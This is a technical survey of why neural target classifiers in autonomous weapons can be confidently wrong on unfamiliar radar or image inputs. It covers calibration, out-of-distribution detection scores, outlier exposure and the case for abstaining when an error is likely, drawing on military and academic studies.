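# Overconfidence and the detection of unfamiliar inputs in autonomous weapons

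## How a target classifier expresses confidence

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It may identify them with a target classifier, a trained neural network that assigns a sensor image to one of a fixed list of object types, such as particular models of tank, truck or missile launcher. The classifier also outputs a percentage with each identification, which engineers usually read as its confidence. Developers train the network on labelled images, and both the identification and the percentage can be accurate for new images that resemble the training set. When an image does not resemble it, the identification can be wrong while the percentage stays high. Researchers call such images out-of-distribution or unfamiliar inputs. Specialists in machine learning and in arms control disagree about whether a classifier can detect these inputs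 and then hold back or alert a person.

In December 2021 Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. Defense One reported his remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program had first worked with a sensor that searched for one surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from nearly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but was confident of being right 90% of the time. He called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

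This is an official's spoken account, with no published data behind it. The report does not include the number of images or the rule for what counted as correct. It is also unclear whether the 90% was an average over individual identifications or an overall estimate of the success rate. The sensor, angle and number of missiles all changed together, so an outsider cannot tell which of them caused the poor performance.

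Later experiments with public data make the fall in accuracy believable. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained networks on radar images of 40 civilian vehicle types taken from some downward angles and tested them at others, keeping the number of training images fixed. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83 to 89% at that angle. Mean accuracy was 57% when the test angle was 15° from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Shaya recorded accuracy and the assigned labels but not confidence, so the results support Simpson's figure of 25% accuracy but provide no evidence about the 90% confidence. Earlier tests had shown a smaller fall. The survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) reported average accuracy of 98% for a 30° view and 76% for a 45° view after training at 17°, but those tests used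 only three vehicle types, which gave the classifiers far fewer chances to confuse one type with another.

Armed forces cannot easily solve the problem by collecting more images. Defense One pointed out that they may have many images of one kind, such as those from overhead drones, and very few of any other. It also noted that pictures of pedestrians from every angle are much easier to get than pictures of Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles.

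### From an image to a percentage

An image reaches the network as a grid of numbers. Layer after layer multiplies and adds these numbers, using weights set during training, until the image has become a list of measurements that engineers call features. A last layer combines the features into one score for each type on the list. The scores have no fixed scale and can be negative. To turn them into probabilities, most classifiers apply the softmax function:

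$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the score for type $k$ and $K$ is the number of listed types. The exponential makes every score positive and stretches the differences between them, and the division makes the results add up to one. The classifier reports the largest of these probabilities, called the maximum softmax probability, as its confidence.

In this example, a classifier chooses among three vehicle types, all from MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of military vehicles. The scores are invented.

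| Listed type | Score | Exponential of score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-72, a main battle tank | 4.0 | 54.60 | 92.6% |
| BMP-2, an infantry fighting vehicle | 1.0 | 2.72 | 4.6% |
| BTR-70, a wheeled personnel carrier | 0.5 | 1.65 | 2.8% |
| Sum | | 58.97 | 100% |

The classifier outputs "T-72" with a stated confidence of 92.6%. The probabilities of the three listed types must add up to 100%, which leaves no share for "none of these". If every score were 3 lower, at 1.0, −2.0 and −2.5, as might happen with an object that matches all three types much less well, the probabilities would be the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Stated confidence cannot fall below one third, the value it takes when the three scores are equal and the probability is split evenly between a tank, a fighting vehicle and a carrier. Networks are known to confidently assign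 a type to images that no person would place in it, and *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) traced this to the closed list of types.

Adding an "anything else" class to the classifier's list, and training it on examples, works only if the developer knows beforehand roughly which unlisted objects the weapon will meet. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested such a class in a small network that learned keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the training examples of everything else. The extra class detected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

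### Calibration

Stated confidence helps an operator only so far as it agrees with how often the classifier is right. That agreement is calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with 100 predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8: if the classifier is calibrated, about 80 of them should be correct. The same must hold at every other level of confidence. A classifier is overconfident when its stated confidence is higher than its actual rate of correct answers. Suppose testers sort 1,000 identifications from each of two imaginary classifiers by stated confidence:

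| Stated confidence | Identifications | Actual accuracy, calibrated classifier | Actual accuracy, overconfident classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 60% | 45% |
| 80% | 300 | 80% | 60% |
| 95% | 500 | 95% | 75% |

The expected calibration error is the average of the gaps, weighted by the number of identifications in each row. It is zero for the calibrated classifier and 19 percentage points for the overconfident one. If Simpson's 90% was an average stated confidence, the gap in the Air Force test was about 65 percentage points.

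Guo and colleagues found that the large image networks of their day were overconfident even on familiar images. They thought training was a likely cause, because once a network labels nearly every training image correctly, further training can still reduce its measured error by pushing the probabilities of the correct labels closer to 100%. They also reported a remedy that takes little computation, called temperature scaling, which divides every score by a single number before the softmax step. Developers choose the number using images held back from training. In the three-type example, dividing the scores by 2 lowers the stated confidence from 92.6% to 71.6% without changing the answer.

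Calibration is a rather undemanding standard because it concerns only averages. A classifier that is right 70% of the time and attaches 70% to every image is perfectly calibrated, yet its percentages give no help in finding the errors. More important for weapons, the average is taken over a particular population of images. Guo and colleagues assume that the training, validation and test images all come from the same distribution. If they do not, good calibration on familiar images does not guarantee good calibration on the others. In the bottom row of the table, the calibrated classifier is right on 475 of the 500 images to which it gives 95%. If we add 100 images of vehicles that are not on its list, and these also receive 95%, the classifier cannot be right about any of them, so its accuracy at that level falls to 475 in 600, or 79%. The drop comes entirely from a change in the mix of objects,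 and nobody knows that mix before an operation.

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image encoders, nearly all of them pretrained, on satellite and aerial images. On clean images, average accuracy was 84% and the calibration error was below 4 points. Under simulated cloud, accuracy fell to 34% at medium severity and 15% at the highest, and almost all the models became overconfident. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images made no useful difference. For the encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial data, the average calibration error under medium cloud was 40.0 points before scaling and 40.3 after. A buyer could not have picked the best-calibrated model in advance either, because the ranking on clean images had almost no relation to the ranking under cloud (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order). The figures do not carry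 over to vehicles, since the clouds were artificial and the task was to classify scenes and land cover. But temperature scaling failed because a correction fitted to clean images contains no information about cloud, and that reason applies to vehicles too.

Not all classifiers are overconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three recent networks were underconfident on familiar photographs. As the photographs got worse, confidence rose relative to accuracy, as it did in older networks, but in these networks the rise partly offset the initial underconfidence and reduced the calibration error. One of the three, ConvNeXt, stayed underconfident even under severe shifts. Recalibrating on familiar images could undo the benefit, and under heavy corruption it left another of the networks worse calibrated than it was without recalibration. Roschewitz, Mehta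 and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, studied real changes, such as a different hospital scanner or a different region. Classifiers adapted from large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, but methods that improved calibration on the changed data often worsened it on the familiar data. Better networks and better training therefore reduce the problem, but testers still cannot infer calibration in the field from calibration in the laboratory.

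### Kinds of unfamiliar input

The correct label for an unfamiliar image can still be one of the classifier's classes. A T-72 seen from nearly overhead is still a T-72, even if the classifier was trained on oblique views. Under such changed conditions, or covariate shift, the distribution of images is different but the relation between an image and its correct label stays the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give nightfall, a blurred camera and heavier fog than the designers expected as causes. New terrain is another cause. When Shaya moved the test from the training scenes to new ones, accuracy dropped from 97% to 23%. Blanking out everything around the vehicle raised it to 31%, so the networks had been relying partly on the ground, which led to errors in the new scenes.

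A semantic shift occurs when the input is a new type of object, so the classifier's list contains no right answer. The new type is "near" if it resembles a listed type and "far" if it does not. For the three-type classifier, a T-62 tank would be very near, because the captions in *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) describe the T-62 and the T-72 in identical words, as tracked medium main battle tanks. A city bus would be far. Nearness is a matter of degree, and a D7 bulldozer, which runs on tracks but carries no gun, falls somewhere in between.

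Low confidence can result from ordinary ambiguity as well as from an unfamiliar object. A BMP-2 half hidden by trees may be so little visible that it could as well be a T-72. Low confidence is then appropriate, even though the training collection contains pictures of this kind. Li and colleagues examined photographs in ImageNet, a large public collection, that fit several labels at once. The networks gave them low confidence although they came from the same source as the training images, and confidence-based scores separated them from objects of new types only a little better than chance. For a weapon, the two cases call for different responses. A second look from another side may settle whether the vehicle is a BMP-2 or a T-72, but further looks cannot produce the right label for a bus if the classifier has no label for buses.

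### Scoring familiarity

A detector is a rule that gives each input a familiarity score and flags the input when the score falls below a threshold. The simplest detector uses stated confidence itself as the score. Suppose that testers run it on five images of familiar vehicles and five of unfamiliar objects:

| Images | Highest score | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
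| Familiar | 98% | 95% | 91% | 84% | 62% |
| Unfamiliar | 93% | 88% | 71% | 55% | 40% |

By convention, researchers set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, then measure the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass. This share is the false acceptance rate (FPR@95 in the technical literature). With only five familiar images, all five have to pass, so the threshold is 62%, the score of a single hard-to-read image. Three of the five unfamiliar objects score higher than that, so the false acceptance rate is 60%. If the operators were willing to have the hard-to-read image flagged, they could raise the threshold to 84%, and the false acceptance rate would drop to 40%.

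The other common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores as more familiar than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. The ten images form 25 such pairs, and the familiar image has the higher score in 19 of them, so the AUROC is 76%. Perfect separation would give 100%, and chance would give 50%. As in this example, a classifier can have a respectable AUROC and a poor false acceptance rate, because AUROC summarizes performance over every possible threshold, while a weapon in use has to operate at a single threshold.

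An AUROC below 50% means that unfamiliar objects tend to look more familiar to the classifier than familiar ones do. In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) found this with real radar images of ships. They trained classifiers on two ship types and used a third as the unknown, with cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels each taking a turn as the unknown in each of two datasets. With stated confidence as the score, the best AUROC among six pretrained models ranged from 42% to 75% across the six combinations of dataset and unknown type, and it was below 50% in three of them.

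### Errors that look like success

Commanders routinely work with unreliable equipment and can plan around a known error rate. In a 2026 Air Force Times article, Katie Livingstone cited Pentagon figures showing that Maven, a US targeting platform, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven was correct less than 30% of the time. Even with accuracy this low, a commander who knows the figures can keep the system out of fog or insist on a second source. Commanders can also manage a visible warning, though it causes some delay.

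A unit that takes a classifier's stated confidence of 90% at face value will prepare for ten wrong identifications in a hundred, whereas Simpson's figures imply 75. If its staff check the least confident identifications first, they will also reach these high-confidence errors last.

Trials that use only vehicle types well covered in training may not expose the weakness, because the system can seem fairly competent on those types. In a further experiment, Shaya trained networks on images of 30 vehicle types at two angles and ten other types at only one, then tested them on all 40 types at the angle missing for the ten. With a 45° gap between the angles, the networks correctly identified 69% of images of the 30 types but only 9% of images of the ten. They labelled about 90% of the images of the ten types as one of the 30.

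Developers can foresee that a steep angle or new terrain will reduce accuracy, and experiments like Shaya's indicate roughly by how much. But at the moment of use, an operator has no sign that the image on the screen is one the classifier is likely to get wrong. *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, examines what failures of this kind mean for the law of war. It describes them as "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate", though the second claim goes too far.

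There are four main views on where a sign that an object is unfamiliar, or a substitute for that sign, could come from. Researchers who build detectors hold that unfamiliar objects leave measurable traces in the network's features, if not in its stated confidence, and that a well-chosen score can pick them up. Advocates of abstention argue that nobody needs to establish whether an image is unfamiliar, as long as the system gives no identification when an error is likely. Li and colleagues, among others, reply that training a network only to tell listed types apart does not require it to learn what distinguishes an unlisted one, and that its confidence can even rise as inputs move away from the training data. Others hold that people must set the limits from outside the classifier by confining the weapon to an operating domain, meaning the places, times, sensors, angles and object types for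 which they have specified and tested it.

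## The case that unfamiliar objects can be detected

A classifier discards most of what it has measured about an object before it calculates a confidence score. The main argument of people who build detectors is that an object of a type that is not among the classifier's categories can therefore receive a high confidence score and still have an unusual combination of features, which a detector might pick up.

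Many of them work for or with the US military. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) has tested detectors on radar images of military vehicles. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University helped the Pentagon set up a centre for measuring trust in AI systems, which has produced a guidebook on developing and testing autonomous weapons. DataEval, a software package for evaluating data and models, includes ready-made detectors for test engineers.

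In SEI's *Out of Distribution Detection*, Eric Heim and Cole Frank imagine a surveillance system that learned to identify vehicles in the desert. When it is moved to snowy mountains, it begins to mistake civilian vehicles for military targets. Developers could respond by modelling what normal data look like, independently of any classifier, or by training a new model that can reject an input or estimate its own uncertainty. Heim and Frank note that such models often need more computing power than front-line equipment has. A detector added to an existing classifier avoids retraining, so it is the practical choice, though they admit that such detectors rely on rules of thumb. Doak and Darling, in *Preliminary Results for Using Uncertainty and Out-of-distribution Detection to Identify Unreliable Predictions*, give another reason to look beyond a model's own uncertainty: most methods of estimating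 it also learn from data, and so have the same gaps in knowledge as the model.

### Four familiarity scores

When stated confidence serves as the familiarity score, engineers often compute it with a temperature, $\tau$:

$$S(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Temperature scaling uses the same division to make the percentages match the classifier's accuracy. Detection depends only on how the percentages rank the images, so they don't have to match the accuracy. *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Inkawhich, 2023) used a temperature of 100. At that setting, the T-72 image from the earlier example, with scores of 4.0, 1.0 and 0.5, drops from 92.6% to 34.06%, barely above the minimum of one third. An image with scores of 6.0, 4.0 and −4.0 gets 34.66%, so it ranks as more familiar than the T-72, whereas at a temperature of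 1 it would get 88.1% and rank as less familiar. The ranking changes because the percentage at a high temperature in effect measures how far the top score is above the average of all the scores, while at a low temperature the second-highest score matters most.

The energy score uses the same type scores but keeps their overall level, which softmax ignores:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = T \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}$$

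Strictly, the energy is the negative of this quantity, so familiar images have low energy. $T$ is again a temperature. With $T = 1$, the T-72 image has an energy score of log 58.97, or 4.08. If all three type scores were 3 lower, the energy score would drop to 1.08, while stated confidence would remain at 92.6%. The energy score can therefore reflect that an object matches every listed type poorly. However, ordinary training does not directly keep the overall level of the scores informative, because the training loss, like stated confidence, depends only on the differences between them. In tests on photographs of cars at the usual 95% threshold, *Mixture Outlier Exposure* (Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues, 2021) found that the energy score flagged 12 percentage points more of the images of far types than stated confidence did, but 12 points fewer of the near ones.

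The Mahalanobis distance goes back a step further, to the features. For each listed type $k$, developers compute the average features of its training images, $\mu_k$. They then measure how far a new image's features, $f(x)$, lie from that average:

$$D_k(x) = \sqrt{(f(x)-\mu_k)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_k)}$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each feature varies among familiar images and which features vary together. Its inverse gives more weight to deviations in directions where familiar images hardly differ. The detector measures the image's distance to the nearest type average and flags the image if the distance is too large. The method assumes that the features of each type follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve (Lee and Kim, 2024, *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*).

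Suppose that a network has only two features and two listed types. Images of the T-72 average (4, 2), and images of the BMP-2 average (12, 2). In both types the first feature has a standard deviation of 2 and the second a standard deviation of 0.5, and they vary independently. The formula then amounts to dividing each deviation by its standard deviation and combining the results by Pythagoras' theorem. Two new images arrive, A and B:

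| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Features | (7, 2) | (4, 4) |
| Ordinary distance to the T-72 average | 3 | 2 |
| Mahalanobis distance to the T-72 average | 3 / 2 = 1.5 | 2 / 0.5 = 4.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance to the BMP-2 average | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| Stated confidence in "T-72" | 88% | 99.97% |

The last row gives the probabilities from a classifier that fits these two types perfectly and assumes they are equally common. With two Gaussian features, 95% of T-72 images lie within a Mahalanobis distance of 2.45 from their average. A threshold at that distance passes image A and flags image B, although the classifier is much more confident about B. The two types do not differ in the second feature, so the classifier's last layer gives it no weight, and B's extreme value does not affect the probabilities. The detector can use that value, but only if the network computes such a feature, which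 Li and colleagues doubt.

Real networks have many more features, which makes the covariance matrix hard to estimate. Inkawhich's network produced 512. With 25 images of each of seven types, or 175 in all, the matrix has no inverse unless developers simplify it. When Zhang and colleagues tried the method on their photographs, the computation returned an error.

A detector can also measure how far a new image's features lie from their nearest neighbours among familiar images, which requires no covariance matrix and no assumption about the shape of the features' distribution. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025), a study from the US Navy and AFRL, describes the steps. Developers first pass a reference set of familiar images through the network, take the features from its last hidden layer, and rescale each image's list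 of features to length one. Rescaling keeps only the direction, so (4, 2) and (8, 4) become the same point. Developers then find the distance from each reference image to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the set. If 99% of 10,000 reference images are to pass, the threshold is the 9,900th smallest of these distances. A new image goes through the same network and rescaling, and the detector flags it if the distance to its $k$-th nearest reference image is greater than the threshold.

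### Outlier exposure

Developers can add any of these scores to a finished classifier. Outlier exposure instead changes how they train it. Besides labelled images of the listed types, the network receives a large collection of other images, the outliers, and training pushes it to spread its probabilities evenly over the listed types whenever it processes one of them. Inkawhich's classifier learned by minimizing

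$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{labelled}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(\tilde{x})\right]$$

The term before the plus sign is the ordinary training loss, averaged over the labelled images. It approaches zero as the probability of the correct type, $p_y$, approaches 100%. The term after it is an average over the outliers, multiplied by $\lambda$, which Inkawhich set to 0.5. That average is smallest when all $K$ types have the same probability. With three types, the minimum is log 3, or 1.10. An outlier with the probabilities from the T-72 example (92.6%, 4.6% and 2.8%) would have a loss of 2.24, and training would adjust the weights to lower its top probability and raise the other two.

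The formula does not cover objects outside the outlier collection, so the method relies on generalization. When the outliers are varied, a network can efficiently keep its confidence low on all of them by being confident only when it finds features typical of the listed types. Its confidence is then also low for other objects without those features, even if the collection contained nothing like them. But a T-62 has most of the features of a T-72, so the training does little to lower the network's confidence when it sees one. The "anything else" class that Li and colleagues tested had a similar weakness.

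### The AFRL experiment

Inkawhich's 2023 AFRL study used a small network by today's standards, but it tested outlier exposure on military vehicles with a wide range of unfamiliar inputs. It also worked with the scarce data typical of military work, as the classifier had at most 25 labelled images of each vehicle type.

Inkawhich first gathered about 100,000 unlabelled radar images from eight public sources. About 90% of them showed ships, and none showed a vehicle from MSTAR. A network learned general radar features from altered copies of these images, made by cropping, flipping, blurring or adding noise. It was trained to give two copies of the same image similar features and copies of different images dissimilar ones. Inkawhich then froze this network and trained a small classifier on top of it with the labelled vehicle images. For outlier exposure, Inkawhich reused the 100,000 radar images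 as the outliers, so the method required no further data.

In each run the classifier learned seven of the ten MSTAR types, chosen at random, and the other three served as new object types. The labelled images showed the vehicles from an elevation of 17° and the test images from 15°. Inkawhich also tried simulated radar images of other vehicles against three kinds of background, as well as handwritten digits and random noise. With 25 labelled images per type and stated confidence as the familiarity score, the AUROC, averaged over 250 runs, was as follows:

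| Unfamiliar input | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 21.3% | 99.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 22.2% | 95.8% |
| Simulated vehicles, grass background | 52.5% | 87.2% |
| Simulated vehicles, "medium" background | 61.2% | 93.6% |
| Simulated vehicles, road background | 68.3% | 97.3% |
| Three held-out MSTAR types | 81.7% | 84.0% |

An AUROC of 21.3% means that the classifier is more confident about the noise than about the real vehicle in nearly four out of five pairs. Flagging high-confidence inputs instead of low-confidence ones would raise the AUROC for noise to 78.7% but lower it for held-out vehicles to 18.3%. Inkawhich was surprised that the inputs least like a vehicle were the hardest to detect, and left the explanation to later work.

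Outlier exposure removed this fault almost completely. The detectors had not been trained on digits or noise, so the result supports the claim that they can learn to give low confidence to inputs unlike any of the outliers. Outlier exposure helped much less with the held-out vehicles, where the gain was 2.3 percentage points. Adding labelled images made a larger difference. With outlier exposure, the AUROC for held-out vehicles rose from 56.0%, close to chance, with one image per type to 76.2% with ten and 84.0% with 25. Even at 84.0%, the detector rates the held-out vehicle as more familiar than the known one in about one pair in six.

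Inkawhich also tested whether the same detector could cope with a change in viewing angle, comparing its scores for known types at the usual angle, known types at 30° and held-out types. Known vehicles at the usual angle mostly scored higher than held-out ones. At 30° their scores fell and overlapped heavily with those of the held-out vehicles. A threshold strict enough to flag most held-out vehicles would therefore also flag most known vehicles at 30°. Inkawhich concluded that this design could not both detect unfamiliar objects well and perform well at new angles.

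A strict threshold withholds more correct identifications when the classifier still works well at the new angle. With four types and 25 images of each, Inkawhich's classifier still identified 81% of vehicles correctly at 30°, so the detector would have withheld many correct identifications. In the Air Force test that Simpson described, accuracy at the new angle was about 25%, so most of the withheld identifications would have been wrong. An operator cannot tell from a low familiarity score which of these situations applies.

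### Why near types are harder

Zhang and colleagues, from Duke University and AFRL, investigated why outlier exposure helps so little with near types. They used four collections of photographs, of aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds, in which the listed types are closely related, such as individual bird species. From each collection they held back between 12 and 55 types as near types, and they used the other three collections as far types. The outliers were photographs from the web, from which they had removed all images related to the four subjects.

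Zhang and colleagues plotted the features and found that the far objects lay in a compact region surrounded by the outliers, so training on the outliers lowered confidence there too. The near objects were spread over a much wider area that the outliers did not reach, and many were close to the clusters of listed types or inside them. Zhang and colleagues therefore made artificial outliers to cover this area. Their method blends an image of a listed type with an outlier, or cuts a patch from one and pastes it into the other, and sets the training target in proportion to the mix. With three listed types and an equal mix, the target is 66.7% for the type in the image and 16.7% for each of the others. Confidence should then decline gradually with distance from the listed types.

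The table gives the false acceptance rate for each collection, averaged over three ways of dividing the types into listed and held-back. "Mixed outliers" refers to the cut-and-paste version.

| Collection | Far types, ordinary training | Far types, outlier exposure | Near types, ordinary training | Near types, outlier exposure | Near types, mixed outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 29% | 1% | 79% | 80% | 71% |
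| Cars | 13% | under 1% | 44% | 48% | 31% |
| Butterflies | 12% | 7% | 67% | 69% | 60% |
| Birds | 31% | 2% | 78% | 79% | 73% |

Plain outlier exposure nearly eliminated false acceptance of far types in three of the four collections, but slightly worsened results for near types in all four. Mixing improved results for near types in all four and raised accuracy on the listed types by about one point. On birds, however, it accepted 8% of far types, compared with 2% for plain outlier exposure. The lowest false acceptance rate for near types was still 31%, on cars. For aircraft, perhaps the closest of these subjects to a military target list, it was 71%.

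Zhang and colleagues also ask whether a detector should flag a leopard as a new type when the classifier has learned "cat" as a single type, since a leopard could be considered an unusual cat. If the classifier's list consists of individual species and leopards aren't on it, a leopard is clearly a new type. Similarly, a T-62 belongs under "main battle tank" but not under "T-72". Developers have to decide how specific the list is before they can measure how well a detector finds unfamiliar types that resemble known ones.

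### Recent radar studies

Inkawhich's figures average over many random choices of held-out vehicles, and the choice can greatly affect the result. Lee and Kim trained a network on five MSTAR types, including the BMP-2 and the BTR-70, and used the other five, including the T-72, the T-62 and the D7 bulldozer, as unknowns. Stated confidence separated the two groups fairly well. When Lee and Kim swapped the groups, the boundary between them became much less distinct. In a real operation nobody can choose which types will be missing from the training data, so a good result with one set of unknowns is weak evidence about another.

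Lee and Kim propose scoring the differences between pairs of feature lists instead of the features themselves. Radar images contain clutter, the reflections from the ground and vegetation around a vehicle. If two images come from similar scenes, subtracting one image's features from the other's should cancel much of the clutter they share and leave more of what distinguishes the vehicles. The subtraction cannot remove random noise, which differs from image to image, and there is less reason to expect it to work when a weapon moves to terrain unlike the training scenes.

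Rainey and colleagues tested nearest-neighbour distance on changed conditions. They trained 50 networks on simulated radar images of ten MSTAR vehicles, with strong artificial noise added, and examined four of the networks in detail. The detector used the noisy simulated images as its reference set, with a threshold meant to pass 99% of them. These are the ranges across the four networks, using the single nearest neighbour:

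| Test images | Share flagged | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, without added noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, elevation close to training | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, elevation about 30° (two types, 114 images) | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of small objects | 100% | not applicable |
| Random noise | 100% | not applicable |

The detector flagged all 14,400 photographs and noise images with all four networks. This supports the view that inputs far from the training data can be detected from a network's features. But among images of known vehicles, the flags did not reliably indicate accuracy. The networks were most accurate on the clean simulated images, yet the detector flagged about half or more of them. At 30°, the network with the highest share of images flagged (96%) was also the most accurate (81%).

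Among real images taken close to the training elevation, a flag did give some indication that the network was wrong. The best network there misidentified 172 of 1,345 images. The detector flagged 432 images, including 96 (56%) of the errors. The other 336 had been identified correctly, so it flagged about 3.5 correct answers for every error it caught. Rainey and colleagues conclude that their detector cannot serve as a measure of how well a classifier performs. Their vehicle images all showed known types, so the experiment does not test how well nearest-neighbour distance would detect a new type of vehicle.

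Detection is more likely to work when the familiar class is a background that developers can record in quantity. Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs*, trained a network only on radar returns from the sea surface without targets. The network compresses each return and then reconstructs it, and a large reconstruction error suggests that something other than sea is present. In simulations and on real maritime recordings, it found more targets than conventional radar detectors did at the same rate of false alarms. The method detects an object on the water but does not identify its type, so it could not stop a target classifier from mistaking an unlisted ship for a listed one.

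### Pretrained features and military testing tools

Supporters of detectors place much of their hope in large pretrained models. A network trained on millions of varied images has had to learn many more distinctions than a short target list requires, so it is more likely to have something like the second feature in the two-feature example, which the detector needed but the classifier did not. DataEval's *Identify out-of-distribution samples*, a tutorial for engineers, makes this case for nearest-neighbour detectors. It recommends pretrained image models for autonomous systems and says they would probably improve its results significantly.

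The tutorial does not test that prediction. It trains a small network on handwritten digits from 0 to 7 and treats 8 and 9 as unfamiliar. With thresholds meant to pass 95% of familiar digits, the six detectors flagged between 4.8% and 37.0% of the eights and nines. Nearest-neighbour distance based on direction did best, while the same method with ordinary distance flagged 21.8%. The tutorial reports detection rates of 86 to 100% for photographs reduced to small grey images. The developers deliberately limited training to three passes through the data, so these figures illustrate the tools but do not show how well they can perform. Even so, the tutorial's general guidance puts detection of very similar inputs at only 10 to 50%.

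Evidence from radar is mixed. Inkawhich's pretraining raised accuracy to 90.6% with 25 images for each of ten vehicle types, compared with 84.5% for the best network trained from scratch. The study did not measure detection without pretraining, so it cannot show that pretraining improved detection. The classifier that was more confident about random noise than about real vehicles also had pretrained features. In the ship tests by Awais and colleagues, which used six pretrained models, stated confidence was not a reliable score either. Both studies scored images by stated confidence, which leaves out most of the information in the features. The argument for pretrained models concerns scores such as nearest-neighbour distance, which neither study tested on radar.

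DataEval's developers designed it to work with the software of the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a project of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO). CDAO's *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022) describes JATIC as a planned set of interoperable tools for rigorous testing of AI models. *CDAO JATIC* (2024), by the software company Kitware, presents the project as a way to overcome fragmented adoption of responsible AI in the Defense Department. Compatibility with JATIC makes DataEval available to military testers, but it does not show that any weapons programme relies on its detectors.

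DataEval gives test engineers functions for flagging single unfamiliar inputs and for detecting drift, in which incoming data gradually diverges from the training data. Drift detection compares whole batches of images, so it is more useful for deciding when to retrain a classifier than for stopping a particular attack. DataEval's *Out of distribution data* divides unfamiliar inputs into corrupted images and valid objects of a new type. A clear image of a T-72 from nearly overhead fits neither category well, although a similar change in viewing angle seems to have made the Air Force program fail.

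The people who build detectors claim high detection rates for far inputs, provided that the score or the training suits the task, but they concede that near ones often go undetected. Heim and Frank add that every detector makes assumptions about what normal data look like, and that developers can rarely verify these for every change a deployment may bring. They think that probably no method will catch every unreliable prediction, and they call detection "a last line of defense", behind rigorous testing, monitors for known kinds of failure and a thorough analysis of the conditions the system can handle. They also warn that an adversary might design inputs to fool both the classifier and its detector.

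## The case for abstaining when an error is likely

Radar tests by Rainey and colleagues showed that a detector that flags unfamiliar images also withholds correct answers. Advocates of abstention think a weapon should instead withhold identifications that are likely to be wrong, without needing to establish whether an image is new.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue at length for abstaining when an error is likely. They define a classifier's scope as the set of inputs that it labels correctly, and a perfect monitor as one that rejects all inputs outside that scope and no others. The scope only partly overlaps with the range of familiar inputs, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs can reject an unfamiliar image that the classifier labels correctly and accept a familiar one that it labels wrongly.

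They also object that nobody can say at what point an input becomes unfamiliar. When they brightened a set of photographs in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Deciding which step made the photographs unfamiliar takes judgement, but testers with labelled images can check whether the network was right.

To measure the difference between detecting novelty and detecting errors, Guérin and colleagues used their knowledge of which collection each image came from to simulate a detector that is never wrong about novelty. They tested it on 54 combinations of network, familiar images and unfamiliar images. When the unfamiliar images showed new types of object, the detector still missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most trials, and all the missed errors were on familiar images. Under changed conditions, it missed more errors and also rejected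 many correct answers. The 7% figure depends on the mix of test images, because a larger share of errors occurs on familiar objects when unfamiliar ones are rarer.

The two camps often use the same scores. Guérin and colleagues would keep stated confidence or the Mahalanobis distance, but judge each by the errors it rejects. This criterion can change which score performs best, as it did when they compared six monitors. It also affects how developers should fit a monitor. Fitting one monitor without the training images that the classifier got wrong raised the share of errors it rejected from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in false alarms.

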